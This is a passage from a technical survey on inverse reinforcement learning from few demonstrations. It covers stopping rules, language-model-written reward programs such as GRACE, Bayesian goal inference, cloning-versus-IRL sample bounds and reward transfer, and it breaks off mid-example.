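In machine teaching, a program computes the most informative demonstrations for a given learner. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this research assumes a teacher who knows the full reward function and how the learner works. That assumption is suitable for studying how few demonstrations could suffice in principle, but a household robot's owner has no reward function to give the program, and if they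 had one, the robot could use it directly.

### Knowing when to stop

A person usually can't tell from a robot's reward function or policy whether it has learned enough, so Trinh and colleagues have the robot judge this itself. Raw reward units mean little to most people, so they measure the loss on a scale from a perfect policy to a random one:

loss = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random).

A loss of 0 means the policy is optimal, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot computes this loss for many rewards sampled from its posterior and takes the 95% value at risk of these losses. When this value falls below the user's threshold, such as 0.3, the robot reports that it has enough demonstrations.

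A finite sample might underestimate the risk, so the robot uses a slightly higher estimate. With 200 sampled rewards, the obvious estimate of the 95% value at risk is the 190th smallest loss. The robot takes the 196th instead, which is at least as large as the true value with 95% probability.

Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts a set of held-back demonstrations. Waiting for the policy to settle was often misleading, since several similar demonstrations leave it unchanged whether or not it is good. Holding demonstrations back was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations. The new rule was also fairly robust to mistakes, wrongly indicating success less than 5% of the time until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

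The older worst-case bounds are too loose to be useful for deciding when to stop. Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 1.6 million demonstrations in the same kind of gridworld to guarantee a loss below 0.1, and 65,000 for a loss below 0.5. However, their bound holds whatever weights the expert has, while the robot's own assessment is only as good as its prior and its model of the expert. The assessment also applies only to the environment for which it was made. In the cup room, the robot can correctly conclude that it has enough demonstrations without knowing whether the owner wants the cup or the corner, but it would have to reassess if someone moved the cup.

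When Trinh and colleagues let the robot use the risk rule to choose states for demonstrations, it needed 13% fewer demonstrations than when a program chose states at random. The reduction seems to have been much larger when people chose. In a study with 11 people who chose their own demonstrations, the robot stopped after seeing actions in 22% of the states in a gridworld and 25% in a driving task, over 60% fewer than in simulations with the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked informative demonstrations. The comparison is rough because participants sometimes designed their own reward functions, but it suggests that a robot should let a willing teacher go first, then ask about what remains unclear.

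### What a question costs the expert

Most of these methods count all queries equally, although some are much harder to answer than others. Labelling a frozen moment of traffic is an odd task, and an expert may not know what to do in a situation they would never have got into. The rules for choosing queries tend to select such situations. As Brown and colleagues gave their driving learner more initial demonstrations, its queries shifted towards rare cases. This is partly intended, because these cases are missing from ordinary demonstrations and may be dangerous.

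An unfamiliar question can also get a less reliable answer. At the fork, one turn gives 0.32 bits if the expert acts with β = 2, but only 0.03 bits if the situation is so strange that β drops to 0.5. A learner that doesn't allow for this will overrate strange questions and then trust the answers too much. The unsolvable mazes, for example, were informative because the simulated expert wandered exactly as the noise model predicts, but a person who couldn't reach any goal would probably stop and ask what was wrong.

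Brown and colleagues also tested critiques, in which the robot acts out its policy from a risky state and the expert marks the good and bad parts. This is easier for the expert, who only has to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Their method took about 0.01 seconds to choose what to show, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method based on information gain, although the earlier method learned more from each critique. When the robot does need the environment changed, it can ask for several runs before the next change. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, these batches can be fairly large without weakening the guarantee.

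There is little evidence about how people cope with such questions. The participants in Trinh and colleagues' study chose their own demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues supplied the driving demonstrations themselves. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Singla and Weinberger (2023) let the learner choose only its viewpoint, so the expert can carry on as usual. In their example, a kitchen robot watches a cook from the side to learn how the knife moves and from the front to learn where the fingers go. But a better view would not separate the cup from the corner, because the owner's route is the same from every angle.

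## Using language models to propose and rewrite reward hypotheses

Most people who saw the robot go from the door to the cup would guess that the owner wanted the cup, because they know what cups are for. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, has picked up much of the same everyday knowledge. It can therefore suggest plausible goals from one or a few demonstrations, much like the meta-learned priors described earlier, but without needing demonstrations of other tasks. It can also write each suggestion as a short program, which people can read, test and edit more easily than a neural network's parameters.

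### How GRACE writes a reward

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward programs in Python and improve them through an evolutionary search. The method starts with a few expert runs and some runs by an agent that acts at random. The language model writes an initial set of programs from a sample of the expert runs, and each program takes a state and returns a number. The model's instructions are to give high rewards in expert states and low rewards elsewhere, and to write code general enough to handle other positions and orientations. The model can also mark which expert states complete the task, in which case the method treats the other expert states as negative examples, along with the random runs.

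Each program r gets a fitness score,

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))],

where each E is an average over states of that kind and D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s)) is the discriminator from adversarial IRL. Suppose π(a | s) is 0.5 throughout. A program that gives 2 to expert states and −2 to negative states has a fitness of −0.31, and one that gives 2 to both has a fitness of −2.82. GRACE chooses programs to rewrite with probability proportional to exp f, so it picks the better one about 12 times as often.

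For each rewrite, GRACE gives the language model the program's code, examples of states that the program scored badly, and the rewards the program gave them. GRACE then adds the new programs to the population, keeps the fittest and repeats. Sapora and colleagues used a population of 20 programs and ran the search for 100 generations.

GRACE can then train a policy on the best program and add that policy's runs to the negative examples. This helps when the policy has found a way to earn a high reward without doing the task. If a program separates the examples correctly but gives the policy too little guidance to learn from, GRACE gives the language model complete expert runs with the reward at every step, and the model rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily along them.

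### Results from eight demonstrations

The main test was BabyAI, a set of gridworlds in which an agent must find objects, pick them up or open doors. GRACE had eight expert runs per level, while the adversarial imitation method GAIL had 2,000. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded. The last row averages the 17 levels that were already public.

| Level | Policy trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
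|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Average of 17 public levels | 74% | 54% | 81% |

GRACE could outperform the true reward because its programs can reward progress towards the goal, while the true reward is given only for success. With only eight runs, GAIL scored near zero on most levels. The comparison somewhat favours GRACE, since GAIL's reward model had to learn from images, while GRACE's programs read a grid of object and colour codes.

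GRACE was less impressive on MuJoCo, a set of simulated bodies that must learn to move. On the four-legged Ant, it scored 5,707 with GPT-4o as the language model, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations and 6,239 for the true reward. On Humanoid, it scored 5,809, compared with 6,521 for GAIL. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers. Finding each MuJoCo reward took about 2,000 calls to the model.

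The published program for Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo body, also shows that readable code still needs careful reading. A comment describes a "strong bonus" when either of two measurements is negative, but the code adds twice the negative number, which is a penalty, and a later line increases the penalty. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Anyone who trusted the comment would misunderstand the reward, although a single test case would reveal the mistake. The program also gives little information about what the expert wants, since it mostly lists the ranges in which expert measurements differ from the learner's.

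### When someone states the goal in words

Eureka, Text2Reward and DrEureka also use language models to write reward code. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), they work from a written description of the task. They don't infer the goal from behaviour. As Sapora and colleagues point out, Eureka also scores its programs with the true reward. An IRL learner never has access to that reward.

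GRACE also uses some text. When one program covers several BabyAI tasks, the program receives an instruction that names the target. In a test on Android phones, the program for setting a timer reads the required time from the instruction. The 12 demonstrations for that task mainly helped the language model infer what a correctly set timer looks like on the screen.

General robot reward models rely on instructions even more. They are usually vision-language models, which process both images and text, and they estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on over a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. In a successful run of T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T. Failed runs often have no such labels, so the model is also trained to predict which of two runs did the task better. It can score an attempt at a new task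 from a video and an instruction, whereas most IRL methods need new demonstrations.

Some methods skip the robot training as well. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities an existing video-language model gives to its next word. *D&A* (2026) also uses an off-the-shelf model and matched Robometer in its own tests.

A single demonstration can still help a great deal. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 3,400 hours of video to compare two moments of a task. If progress rises from 40% to 70%, the model should output 0.5, because the robot has completed half of what remained. If progress falls from 40% to 10%, it should output −0.75, because the robot has lost three quarters of its progress. For a new task, they fine-tuned the model on one human demonstration and used its progress estimates for potential shaping.

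On eight real-world tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 95.2% of the time after about 150 practice runs. Robots rewarded only for success reached 68.0%, and behavioural cloning from 50 demonstrations reached 9.8%. In a test on three of the tasks, leaving out the one demonstration lowered success from 85.0% to 63.2%. Tan and colleagues stress that their shaping doesn't change which policy is best. However, the reward for success also comes from the model, which counts the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 95%, so a wrong estimate can still change what the robot learns.

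Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. For the best three, the run with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. None of the 27 reliably detected when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best combined precision and recall on this test, detected only 24% of the losses. Accuracy can also vary a lot between robots. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's average error on a five-point scale was 0.37 on one dataset and 1.49 on another.

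Language models are useful when the owner can say what they want. They don't solve the original problem in IRL, where the owner can do the task but can't describe what counts as doing it well.

### Combining proposals with Bayes' rule

GRACE's fitness measures how well a reward program separates expert states from other states. Bayesian methods instead measure how likely an expert with a given reward would have been to take the demonstrated actions. They need a list of reward hypotheses to compare, which a language model can supply.

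Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, combined the two steps, although their proposals came from a simple model of letter sequences. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled. When the person puts "i" on top of "nk", the letter model proposes "pink". The person then puts "t" on the loose "p" block. The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p", so the word becomes much less likely.

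At each step, the method proposes new goals and gives each goal g the weight

P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g),

where P(g) is the prior and Q(g) is the probability that the proposer suggests g. Dividing by Q keeps the proposer's favourites from getting extra credit. Suppose the cup and the corner are equally likely in advance and explain the robot's route equally well, but the proposer suggests the cup nine times out of ten. Each cup proposal then gets a ninth of the weight of a corner proposal, and on average the two goals end up equally probable.

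The average probability on the true word was 7.2% without Bayesian weighting and 15.6% with it, using ten proposals per step from a crude proposer that completed a random tower. A better proposer, which usually completed the latest tower, raised these averages to 13.9% and 18.4%. The averages are low partly because they include early guesses among hundreds of possible words. Exact inference over all the words was about as accurate but took far more computation.

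Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used GPT-4o to write 20 hypotheses and estimate how likely each action was under each one. In their test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Applying Bayes' rule to the estimates gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o was asked directly and 11.9% when it was prompted to reason step by step. With two other prompting methods, confidence increased that the person preferred Chinese food, the final choice.

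It helps to have the language model estimate the terms in Bayes' rule and then use the rule to compute the update. *AutoToM* (2025) and *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) take a similar approach. But the accuracy of the posterior still depends on the language model's estimates of how people act.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling get those probabilities from a robot planner instead. A vision-language model uses one to three demonstrations to write programs that describe the goals, their order and any constraints. One program tells the robot to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The planner checks whether someone with that intention would plausibly have chosen those steps and made those movements. It also checks whether the program is specific enough, since "put things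 in the pot" would also permit many other behaviours. The vision-language model then uses the scores to propose better programs.

The robot applies the winning program to a new scene and plans its own movements. The method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and by 28 with three, compared with vision-language planning without this inference. It doesn't learn new movements, and the robot could only pick things up, move them and put them down.

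### Revising a reward by rewriting it

In the earlier example of the cat asleep on the carpet, gradient steps and Bayes' rule can only adjust the weights of existing features, but a language model can rewrite the program to penalize disturbing the cat. A later section covers other ways to add missing features.

GRACE similarly refined a reward program in BabyAI. An early version gave full reward whenever the agent was next to the target. After many rewrites, the program used the direction the agent was facing and gave full reward only when the target was directly in front of it. However, the method can add only what a program can compute from the state. Sapora and colleagues point out that even "navigate to the cat" is hard to write as code if the state is a camera image, so they suggest letting programs call separate image-recognition models.

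Rewriting also lacks some of the guarantees of gradient ascent. With a linear reward and known dynamics, gradient ascent on the maximum-entropy likelihood approaches the best fit the features allow. GRACE keeps its fittest programs, so the best score on a fixed set of examples can't fall, but the language model may never write the right program.

GRACE's population of programs doesn't measure uncertainty. GRACE chooses programs according to their average fitness, so its preference for a better program doesn't strengthen just because there are more examples. If one program's average fitness is 0.1 higher than another's, GRACE favours it by a factor of about 1.1, whether there are ten examples or a thousand. In a Bayesian update, an average difference of 0.1 in log-likelihood over 100 independent observations favours the better hypothesis by a factor of about 22,000.

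Adding Bayes' rule only partly fixes this. The posterior in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* covers a finite pool of programs, and their probabilities add up to one even if all the programs are wrong. If the pool contains only "fetch the cup" and "avoid the carpet", the learner can be nearly certain that the goal is to fetch the cup even if the owner was sending the robot to charge.

### Familiar tests, small samples and conventional goals

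A language model may do well on a public benchmark because it saw the benchmark's code during training. To test for this, Sapora and colleagues built three new BabyAI levels. On two of them, even the policy trained on the true reward almost always failed, so those levels are of little use for judging GRACE. On the third, the agent had to open the door that matched the colour of a key. GRACE reached 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward and 20% for GAIL. On the public levels, GRACE had matched or beaten the true reward in 14 of 17 cases. One level is too little evidence to tell whether GRACE did worse because the level was unfamiliar or because it was harder, so the concern remains. However, an early program got some of the benchmark's colour codes wrong and a later rewrite corrected them, so the model was not simply copying remembered code.

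Overfitting to the eight demonstrations seems to be a smaller problem, at least within a level. Sapora and colleagues tested the programs on hundreds of held-out expert and random runs, and the programs gave all the expert states higher rewards than the states from random runs. But this is an easy test, because an agent acting at random rarely comes close to completing a task. The programs also passed it on the matching-door level, where the policy succeeded only 35% of the time.

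Near-misses, in which the reward captures only part of the task, are harder. When a level required the agent to open two doors in order, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order. Another level required moving two balls into different rooms, but some programs checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. The learner's own attempts may supply one, but if they don't, someone has to notice the mistake before providing an example.

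A conventional but wrong goal is the hardest mistake to catch because it may fit every example. GRACE rewrites a program when the program scores states incorrectly. If the owner always sends the robot to the corner where the cup stands, a program that rewards reaching the cup makes no errors, so nothing prompts the language model to propose charging as the goal. The timer program also relies on a convention when it treats a number without a unit as minutes, which is probably what most people mean but would be wrong for someone who meant seconds.

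A language model's knowledge of what people usually want therefore helps less the more unusual the owner is. One run with the cup moved would give GRACE the error it needs, but someone has to think to collect it. The language model could also list several goals that fit the existing runs, so that the robot can ask for a demonstration that would tell them apart.

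## Whether inferring a reward needs fewer demonstrations than copying actions

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the expert's actions. It is much simpler than the methods described so far because it needs no reward, planning or model of the environment. The case for IRL is that a reward is often a shorter description of behaviour than a policy, so it should take fewer demonstrations to learn. For a robot crossing a floor divided into squares, "reach the cup" is one goal regardless of the floor's size, while a policy needs an action for every square. If the robot can practise in the house, it can work out the individual moves from the goal.

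The case for cloning is that the demonstrations already contain everything the learner knows about the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that turning data into a reward first can lose information but can't create any. They were writing about language models, and they argue that learning a reward first is often worthwhile anyway. Defenders of cloning add that, with a good set of candidate policies, cloning needs about as few demonstrations as any alternative.

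### How mistakes compound

A cloned policy learns only from states the expert visited. This limitation was a problem for ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving in 1988. A human driver stays close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings don't show how to return after drifting away.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and each correct step earns a reward of 1. The table compares a robot that recovers immediately, losing only one step's reward, with one that never recovers and also loses the reward for every remaining step.

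| Steps in the run | Expected loss if it recovers | Expected loss if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

If the run is ten times as long, the loss is 10 times as large in the first case and about 70 times as large in the second. When mistakes are rare, the loss in the second case is roughly εH²/2, where ε is the error rate and H is the number of steps.

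The older analysis of cloning combined this effect with an estimate of the error rate from n demonstrations. Up to a constant, it bounded the loss by

RH log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and 1 − δ is the confidence. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the run's length. For years this was a main argument for methods that let the robot practise, or that ask the expert what to do in states the robot has reached.

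### Counting mistakes per run

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning trained by maximum likelihood does better than this. They analyzed whole runs. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, both face the same states with the same probabilities, so a disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is choosing the actions. The clone loses reward only in runs with a disagreement, and it loses at most R in each. A clone that would disagree somewhere in 1% of the expert's runs therefore loses at most 1% of R on average, even if it never recovers from a mistake.

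The resulting bound is

loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

so the length of the run matters only through R. This may seem to contradict the table, but the table holds the error rate per step fixed. A policy that errs on 1% of steps disagrees with the expert in 63% of 100-step runs and only 10% of 10-step runs. Longer demonstrations therefore expose it sooner.

Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking body and the Atari game Beamrider. With the expert's total reward held constant, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the run. The shortfall did grow with length in a task where the learner had to close long sequences of brackets. They attribute that growth to the expert's policy, which has to be more complicated for longer sequences.

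The result depends on three conditions. First, the candidates must include the expert's policy; if the best candidate errs on a fraction ε of steps, the loss can again be of order RHε. Second, the policy must share its parameters across steps, as most neural networks do, because separate parameters for each step bring back the extra factor of H. Third, the expert must be deterministic for the loss to fall at the fast 1/n rate. With a noisy expert, the loss can fall as slowly as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations can again grow with H². This is a serious limitation because people usually give noisy demonstrations.

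The bound is also uninformative for a few demonstrations. With just two candidate policies and 95% confidence, it equals 35R/n, so it guarantees nothing until there are 36 demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues also prove that on some tasks every learner loses at least on the order of H/n, even if it is given the dynamics and can query the expert during practice. IRL therefore can't beat cloning on every task, and any advantage it has must depend on properties of the task.

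### When IRL and cloning are the same problem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour narrow down what that something could be. They prove that cloning over a set of policies is the same problem as maximum causal entropy IRL over a matching set of rewards. For each candidate policy π, the matching reward is

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s),

where α is the weight on the bonus for randomness.

The log term in Belomestny and colleagues' formula, α log π, restates the policy π as a reward. An agent that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus follows π. Its best achievable total from any state, including the bonus, is exactly zero, so it gains nothing by planning ahead. The IRL loss is this best achievable total minus the reward the expert collected. Because the total is always zero, the loss equals −α times the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is the loss that cloning minimises. The two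 methods therefore select the same policy from any data set, however small.

If a learner starts from a set of rewards, IRL on finite data matches maximum likelihood only when the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise, the IRL loss also depends on chance. For example, if the robot's wheels slipped during a demonstration, the expert collected less reward despite choosing well. The likelihood depends only on the expert's choices, so it avoids this noise. However, when the dynamics are random, the likelihood loss is generally not convex, and a program may fail to find the best fit.

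Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for learning from people's preferences between a language model's answers. Learning a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the rewards and policies match and the optimisation is exact.

A cloned policy can replace the reward for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy as a reward. According to the paper, this reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. The result assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, but after five demonstrations a clone's log-probabilities in unvisited states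 are mostly guesses.

If IRL of this kind needs fewer demonstrations than cloning, the advantage must come from a better-chosen set of rewards or from using the environment.

### When a reward is the shorter description

Suppose a robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid with four actions per square, and the expert is heading for one unknown square. The 100 possible goals give 100 policies if a fixed rule breaks ties between equally short routes. A clone that doesn't use goals has to consider every way of assigning actions to squares, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ policies. For a loss of a tenth of R at 95% confidence, Foster and colleagues' bound requires about 660 demonstrations with 100 policies and 11,400 with 4¹⁰⁰. The bound is loose, but the ratio of 17 illustrates how much a good set of rewards can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. A clone could also choose from the 100 policies, but someone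 would first have to know the map and plan a route to each goal, so the reduction here depends on both the set of rewards and the use of the environment.

A reward can also be shorter because it doesn't specify choices that don't matter. If an owner only wants the robot to reach the cup, six routes are equally good. A clone is trained to match how often the owner takes each route, even though the owner doesn't care which one the robot takes.

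Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, analyse this advantage in one-step tasks, such as answering a question that has many correct answers. In one example, the first hypothesis is that only answer A is correct, and the second is that both A and B are. The first is true, so every demonstration shows A, which fits both hypotheses. A learner that maximises likelihood over all the policies that either hypothesis allows will copy A on questions it has seen, but it may answer B on a new question because the data contain no evidence against B.

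Their own learner gives every reward hypothesis a weight and picks the answer with the most weight behind it. In this example it picks A, which is correct either way. After each demonstration it makes two changes:

1. It sets the weight to zero for any hypothesis that counts the expert's answer as wrong.
2. It doubles the weight of any remaining hypothesis that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

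The total weight never rises, and the true hypothesis's weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. With N hypotheses, the learner can therefore make at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine when N is 1,000, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong. Part of its advantage comes from hedging between rewards, which a method that fits a single reward doesn't do. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover this learner.

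Joshi and colleagues also show that, if the expert is optimal, assuming a small set of possible rewards is weaker than assuming a small set of possible policies. Any set of policies can be converted into a set of rewards no larger than itself by defining a reward for each policy that equals 1 for any action the policy might take. The reverse conversion fails when several actions are equally good, because the expert can choose among them with any probabilities, and so one reward has infinitely many optimal policies. If every situation has a single correct action, each reward has only one optimal policy, and assuming a small set of rewards is no longer weaker. In their tasks, actions don't affect later situations, so the result doesn't cover compounding mistakes.

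Swamy and colleagues suggest a further reason. In many tasks, checking a result is easier than producing one, so a learner may need less data to find a simple reward than to find the complicated policy that does well on it, even if both use the same kind of network. This explanation had the most support of those they tested. Their evidence comes from language models and preferences, so it only indirectly supports the claim for robots learning from a few demonstrations.

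### What practice in the environment adds

Three well-known methods combine features of cloning and IRL. The first, GAIL, introduced by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon in 2016, trains a classifier to tell the expert's states and actions from the robot's, and rewards the robot when the classifier misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. Once the robot succeeds, the classifier can no longer separate the two, so it can't be used as a description of what the expert wants. With one demonstration, the classifier can memorise the recorded states. In the BabyAI tests described earlier, GAIL scored near zero on most levels with eight demonstrations, and in Liu and Zhang's tests a variant of cloning beat it.

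SQIL, from 2020, replaces the classifier with fixed rewards of 1 for the moves in the demonstrations and 0 for the moves the robot makes in practice. It then runs ordinary Q-learning with a bonus for randomness. Suppose the only demonstration goes round the edge of the cup room, and the robot is on the carpet. Cloning has no example from that square. With SQIL, going up takes the robot back to the demonstrated route, where one more demonstrated move earns a reward of 1, or 0.9 after discounting. Going right earns nothing, although it leads to the cup just as quickly. Practice can therefore teach a robot to recover from a mistake, but with one demonstration it learns to return to the expert's path regardless of the goal.

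IQ-Learn, from 2021, trains a single network to estimate Q-values. These determine both the policy and, through the inverse Bellman equation that ValueWalk also uses, the reward. IQ-Learn can train on demonstrations alone or combine them with practice in the environment. In the QVIRL tests, it beat behavior cloning on both Atari games.

The strongest evidence that using the environment helps comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments in simulated houses, where IRL from scratch beat cloning by 61 percentage points in familiar houses. The IRL learner had access to the whole house, whereas cloning used only what was in the demonstrations.

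### A faster rate for adversarial imitation

Zhou, Li and colleagues proved a faster rate for an adversarial method related to GAIL in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026). The method adds one penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy and another that grows with the square of the reward. After N demonstrations and K practice runs, the error is at most of order 1/N + 1/K, even if the expert is noisy.

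The squared penalty reduces the effect of sampling error, as a simple example shows. Let g be the difference between how often the expert and the robot take some action, and let the reward r for that action be between −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the largest gap any reward can give is |g|. With a penalty of r²/2, the gap is largest when r = g, where it equals g²/2. Suppose the robot already matches the expert, but sampling error in 100 demonstrations makes g look like 0.1. The apparent gap is then 0.1 without the penalty and 0.005 with it. With 10,000 demonstrations the sampling error falls to 0.01, so the first gap shrinks tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

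The penalty also shrinks real differences. If the robot really differs from the expert by 0.1, the penalised gap is also 0.005. To be sure the ordinary gap is below ε in this example, the learner must bring the penalised gap below ε²/2, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, as before. Zhou and colleagues say their result concerns this regularised objective and doesn't contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation. The table, based on their comparison, shows how the data needed for an error of ε grows.

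| Method | Expert | Error measured | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning by maximum likelihood | Deterministic | Lost reward | 1/ε | None |
| Cloning by maximum likelihood | Noisy | Lost reward | 1/ε² | None |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, linear reward | Either | KL divergence | 1/ε | None, but needs access to the environment |
| OPT-AIL, an adversarial method from 2024 | Either | Lost reward | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
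| Zhou and colleagues' method | Either | Regularised gap | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The third row is the 1/n rate for IRL described earlier. It doesn't show that IRL beats cloning when the expert is noisy, because a KL divergence of ε can still allow a reward loss of order √ε. None of these rates is better than cloning's when measured by lost reward.

### How much one run can teach

Some experiments have produced good results from a single demonstration. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each action as random and learn its whole distribution. In their version of HalfCheetah, for example, a two-legged body that runs too fast has a 10% chance of losing 70 points. The experts had learned to avoid such risks. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

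| Body | Ten demonstrations | Five | Three | One | Cloning with ten | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,441 | 3,502 | 3,238 | 2,828 | 3,540 |
| Hopper | 886 | 889 | 893 | 749 | 346 | 892 |
| Walker2d | 1,526 | 1,291 | 1,144 | 1,152 | 1,321 | 1,478 |

Going from ten demonstrations to one lowered the return by 9% on HalfCheetah, 15% on Hopper and 25% on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah score for ten demonstrations may be a mistake, because both the score and its margin of error are identical to the expert's. The paper's main comparison lists 3,469 instead, which would make the drop 7%.

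With one demonstration, the method still outperformed cloning with ten on two of the three bodies. Wu and colleagues did not report cloning with one demonstration, so their results don't show which method's performance drops more when data are scarce. Their method trains only on the recordings, so practice can't explain its lead. Wu and colleagues say the clone overfitted, so a better-regularised clone might have done better.

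Running tasks also make few-shot learning look easier than it is. The body starts in nearly the same pose every time, the goal never changes, and the run repeats a single stride. If a stride takes 20 time steps, a 1,000-step demonstration contains 50 examples of it, and a second demonstration mostly repeats the first. Foster and colleagues describe walking as "stateless", meaning that a longer walk is no harder to learn.

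By contrast, if an errand involves a cup that is equally likely to be in any of ten places, one demonstration shows the cup in one place, and ten show it in 6.5 different places on average. If a learner's return on this task fell by only 9% when it had one demonstration instead of ten, it would have learned something general about cups.

### Where each side is right

Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL when a few reward features explain the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly, as in a maze with one goal. They recommend cloning when the policy is simple but none of the candidate rewards produces it, as when someone always turns left out of habit. With deterministic dynamics and a model that fits the expert, the number of demonstrations each method needs grows in proportion to its number of weights.

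The rest of the evidence also suggests that cloning is a good choice when the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet, or when nobody can simulate the environment or let the robot practise, and that IRL is more useful when many actions are equally good, when starting points and goals vary, or when the robot will drift into states the expert never visited. In that last case, IRL helps only if the robot can plan or practise in the environment. Practising for a million steps to save ten demonstrations is worthwhile in a simulator, but probably not in a real kitchen.

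The remaining disagreement is about how much of IRL's advantage comes from its set of rewards and how much from the environment. An experiment could separate the two by training four learners on the same one, two, five and ten demonstrations:

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible network | Ordinary cloning | SQIL or GAIL |
| Short list of reward features | IRL with dynamics estimated from the demonstrations | IRL with practice |

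Comparing the columns would show how much practice helps, and comparing the rows would show how much the reward features help. The goals and layouts would have to vary between runs, and the clone would need as much tuning as the other learners. Xu and colleagues' house experiments nearly fill the top row, since their reward network was also flexible, and the environment accounted for most of a 61-point difference there. The bottom row matters most for a household robot that can't practise much, and a fair test would include owners whose wishes the feature list doesn't quite cover.

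## Whether an inferred reward holds in new environments

The main promise of IRL is that an inferred reward carries over to new environments. An owner who wants a cup still wants it after the furniture has moved or the robot has new wheels. But a reward that fits the demonstrations may depend on incidental features of the place where the expert gave them. For example, it may reward the robot for going through a certain door, which helps only as long as that door leads to the cup.

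An environment can be new in three ways, and different tests vary different ones.

| What is new | What the reward must do | Tests that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Be right in states the expert seldom visited | Lunar Lander and the running bodies, though their starts vary little |
| The objects or layout | Recognise things wherever they are | BabyAI, and Xu and colleagues' rearranged sprites and unseen houses |
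| The dynamics | Not depend on where each action used to lead | PEMIRL's maze with a moved barrier, and the mazes and random environments from the work on active choice |

Moving a wall changes the dynamics, because the squares stay the same and only the results of some moves change. Most of the theory is about this case. Moving the cup changes the layout, and whether the inferred reward still holds then depends mainly on a prior or on features such as "at the cup". New starting states are the easiest case, because the inferred reward is only at risk of being wrong in places the demonstrations didn't cover.

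### One changed door

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors, the left to the kitchen and the right to the study. Each room has a cup, and the run ends when the robot takes one. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Two rewards fit the owner's behaviour equally well.

| Action | "Cups" reward | "Doors" reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the left door | 0 | 9 |
| Go through the right door | 0 | 7.2 |
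| Take the kitchen cup | 10 | 0 |
| Take the study cup | 8 | 0 |

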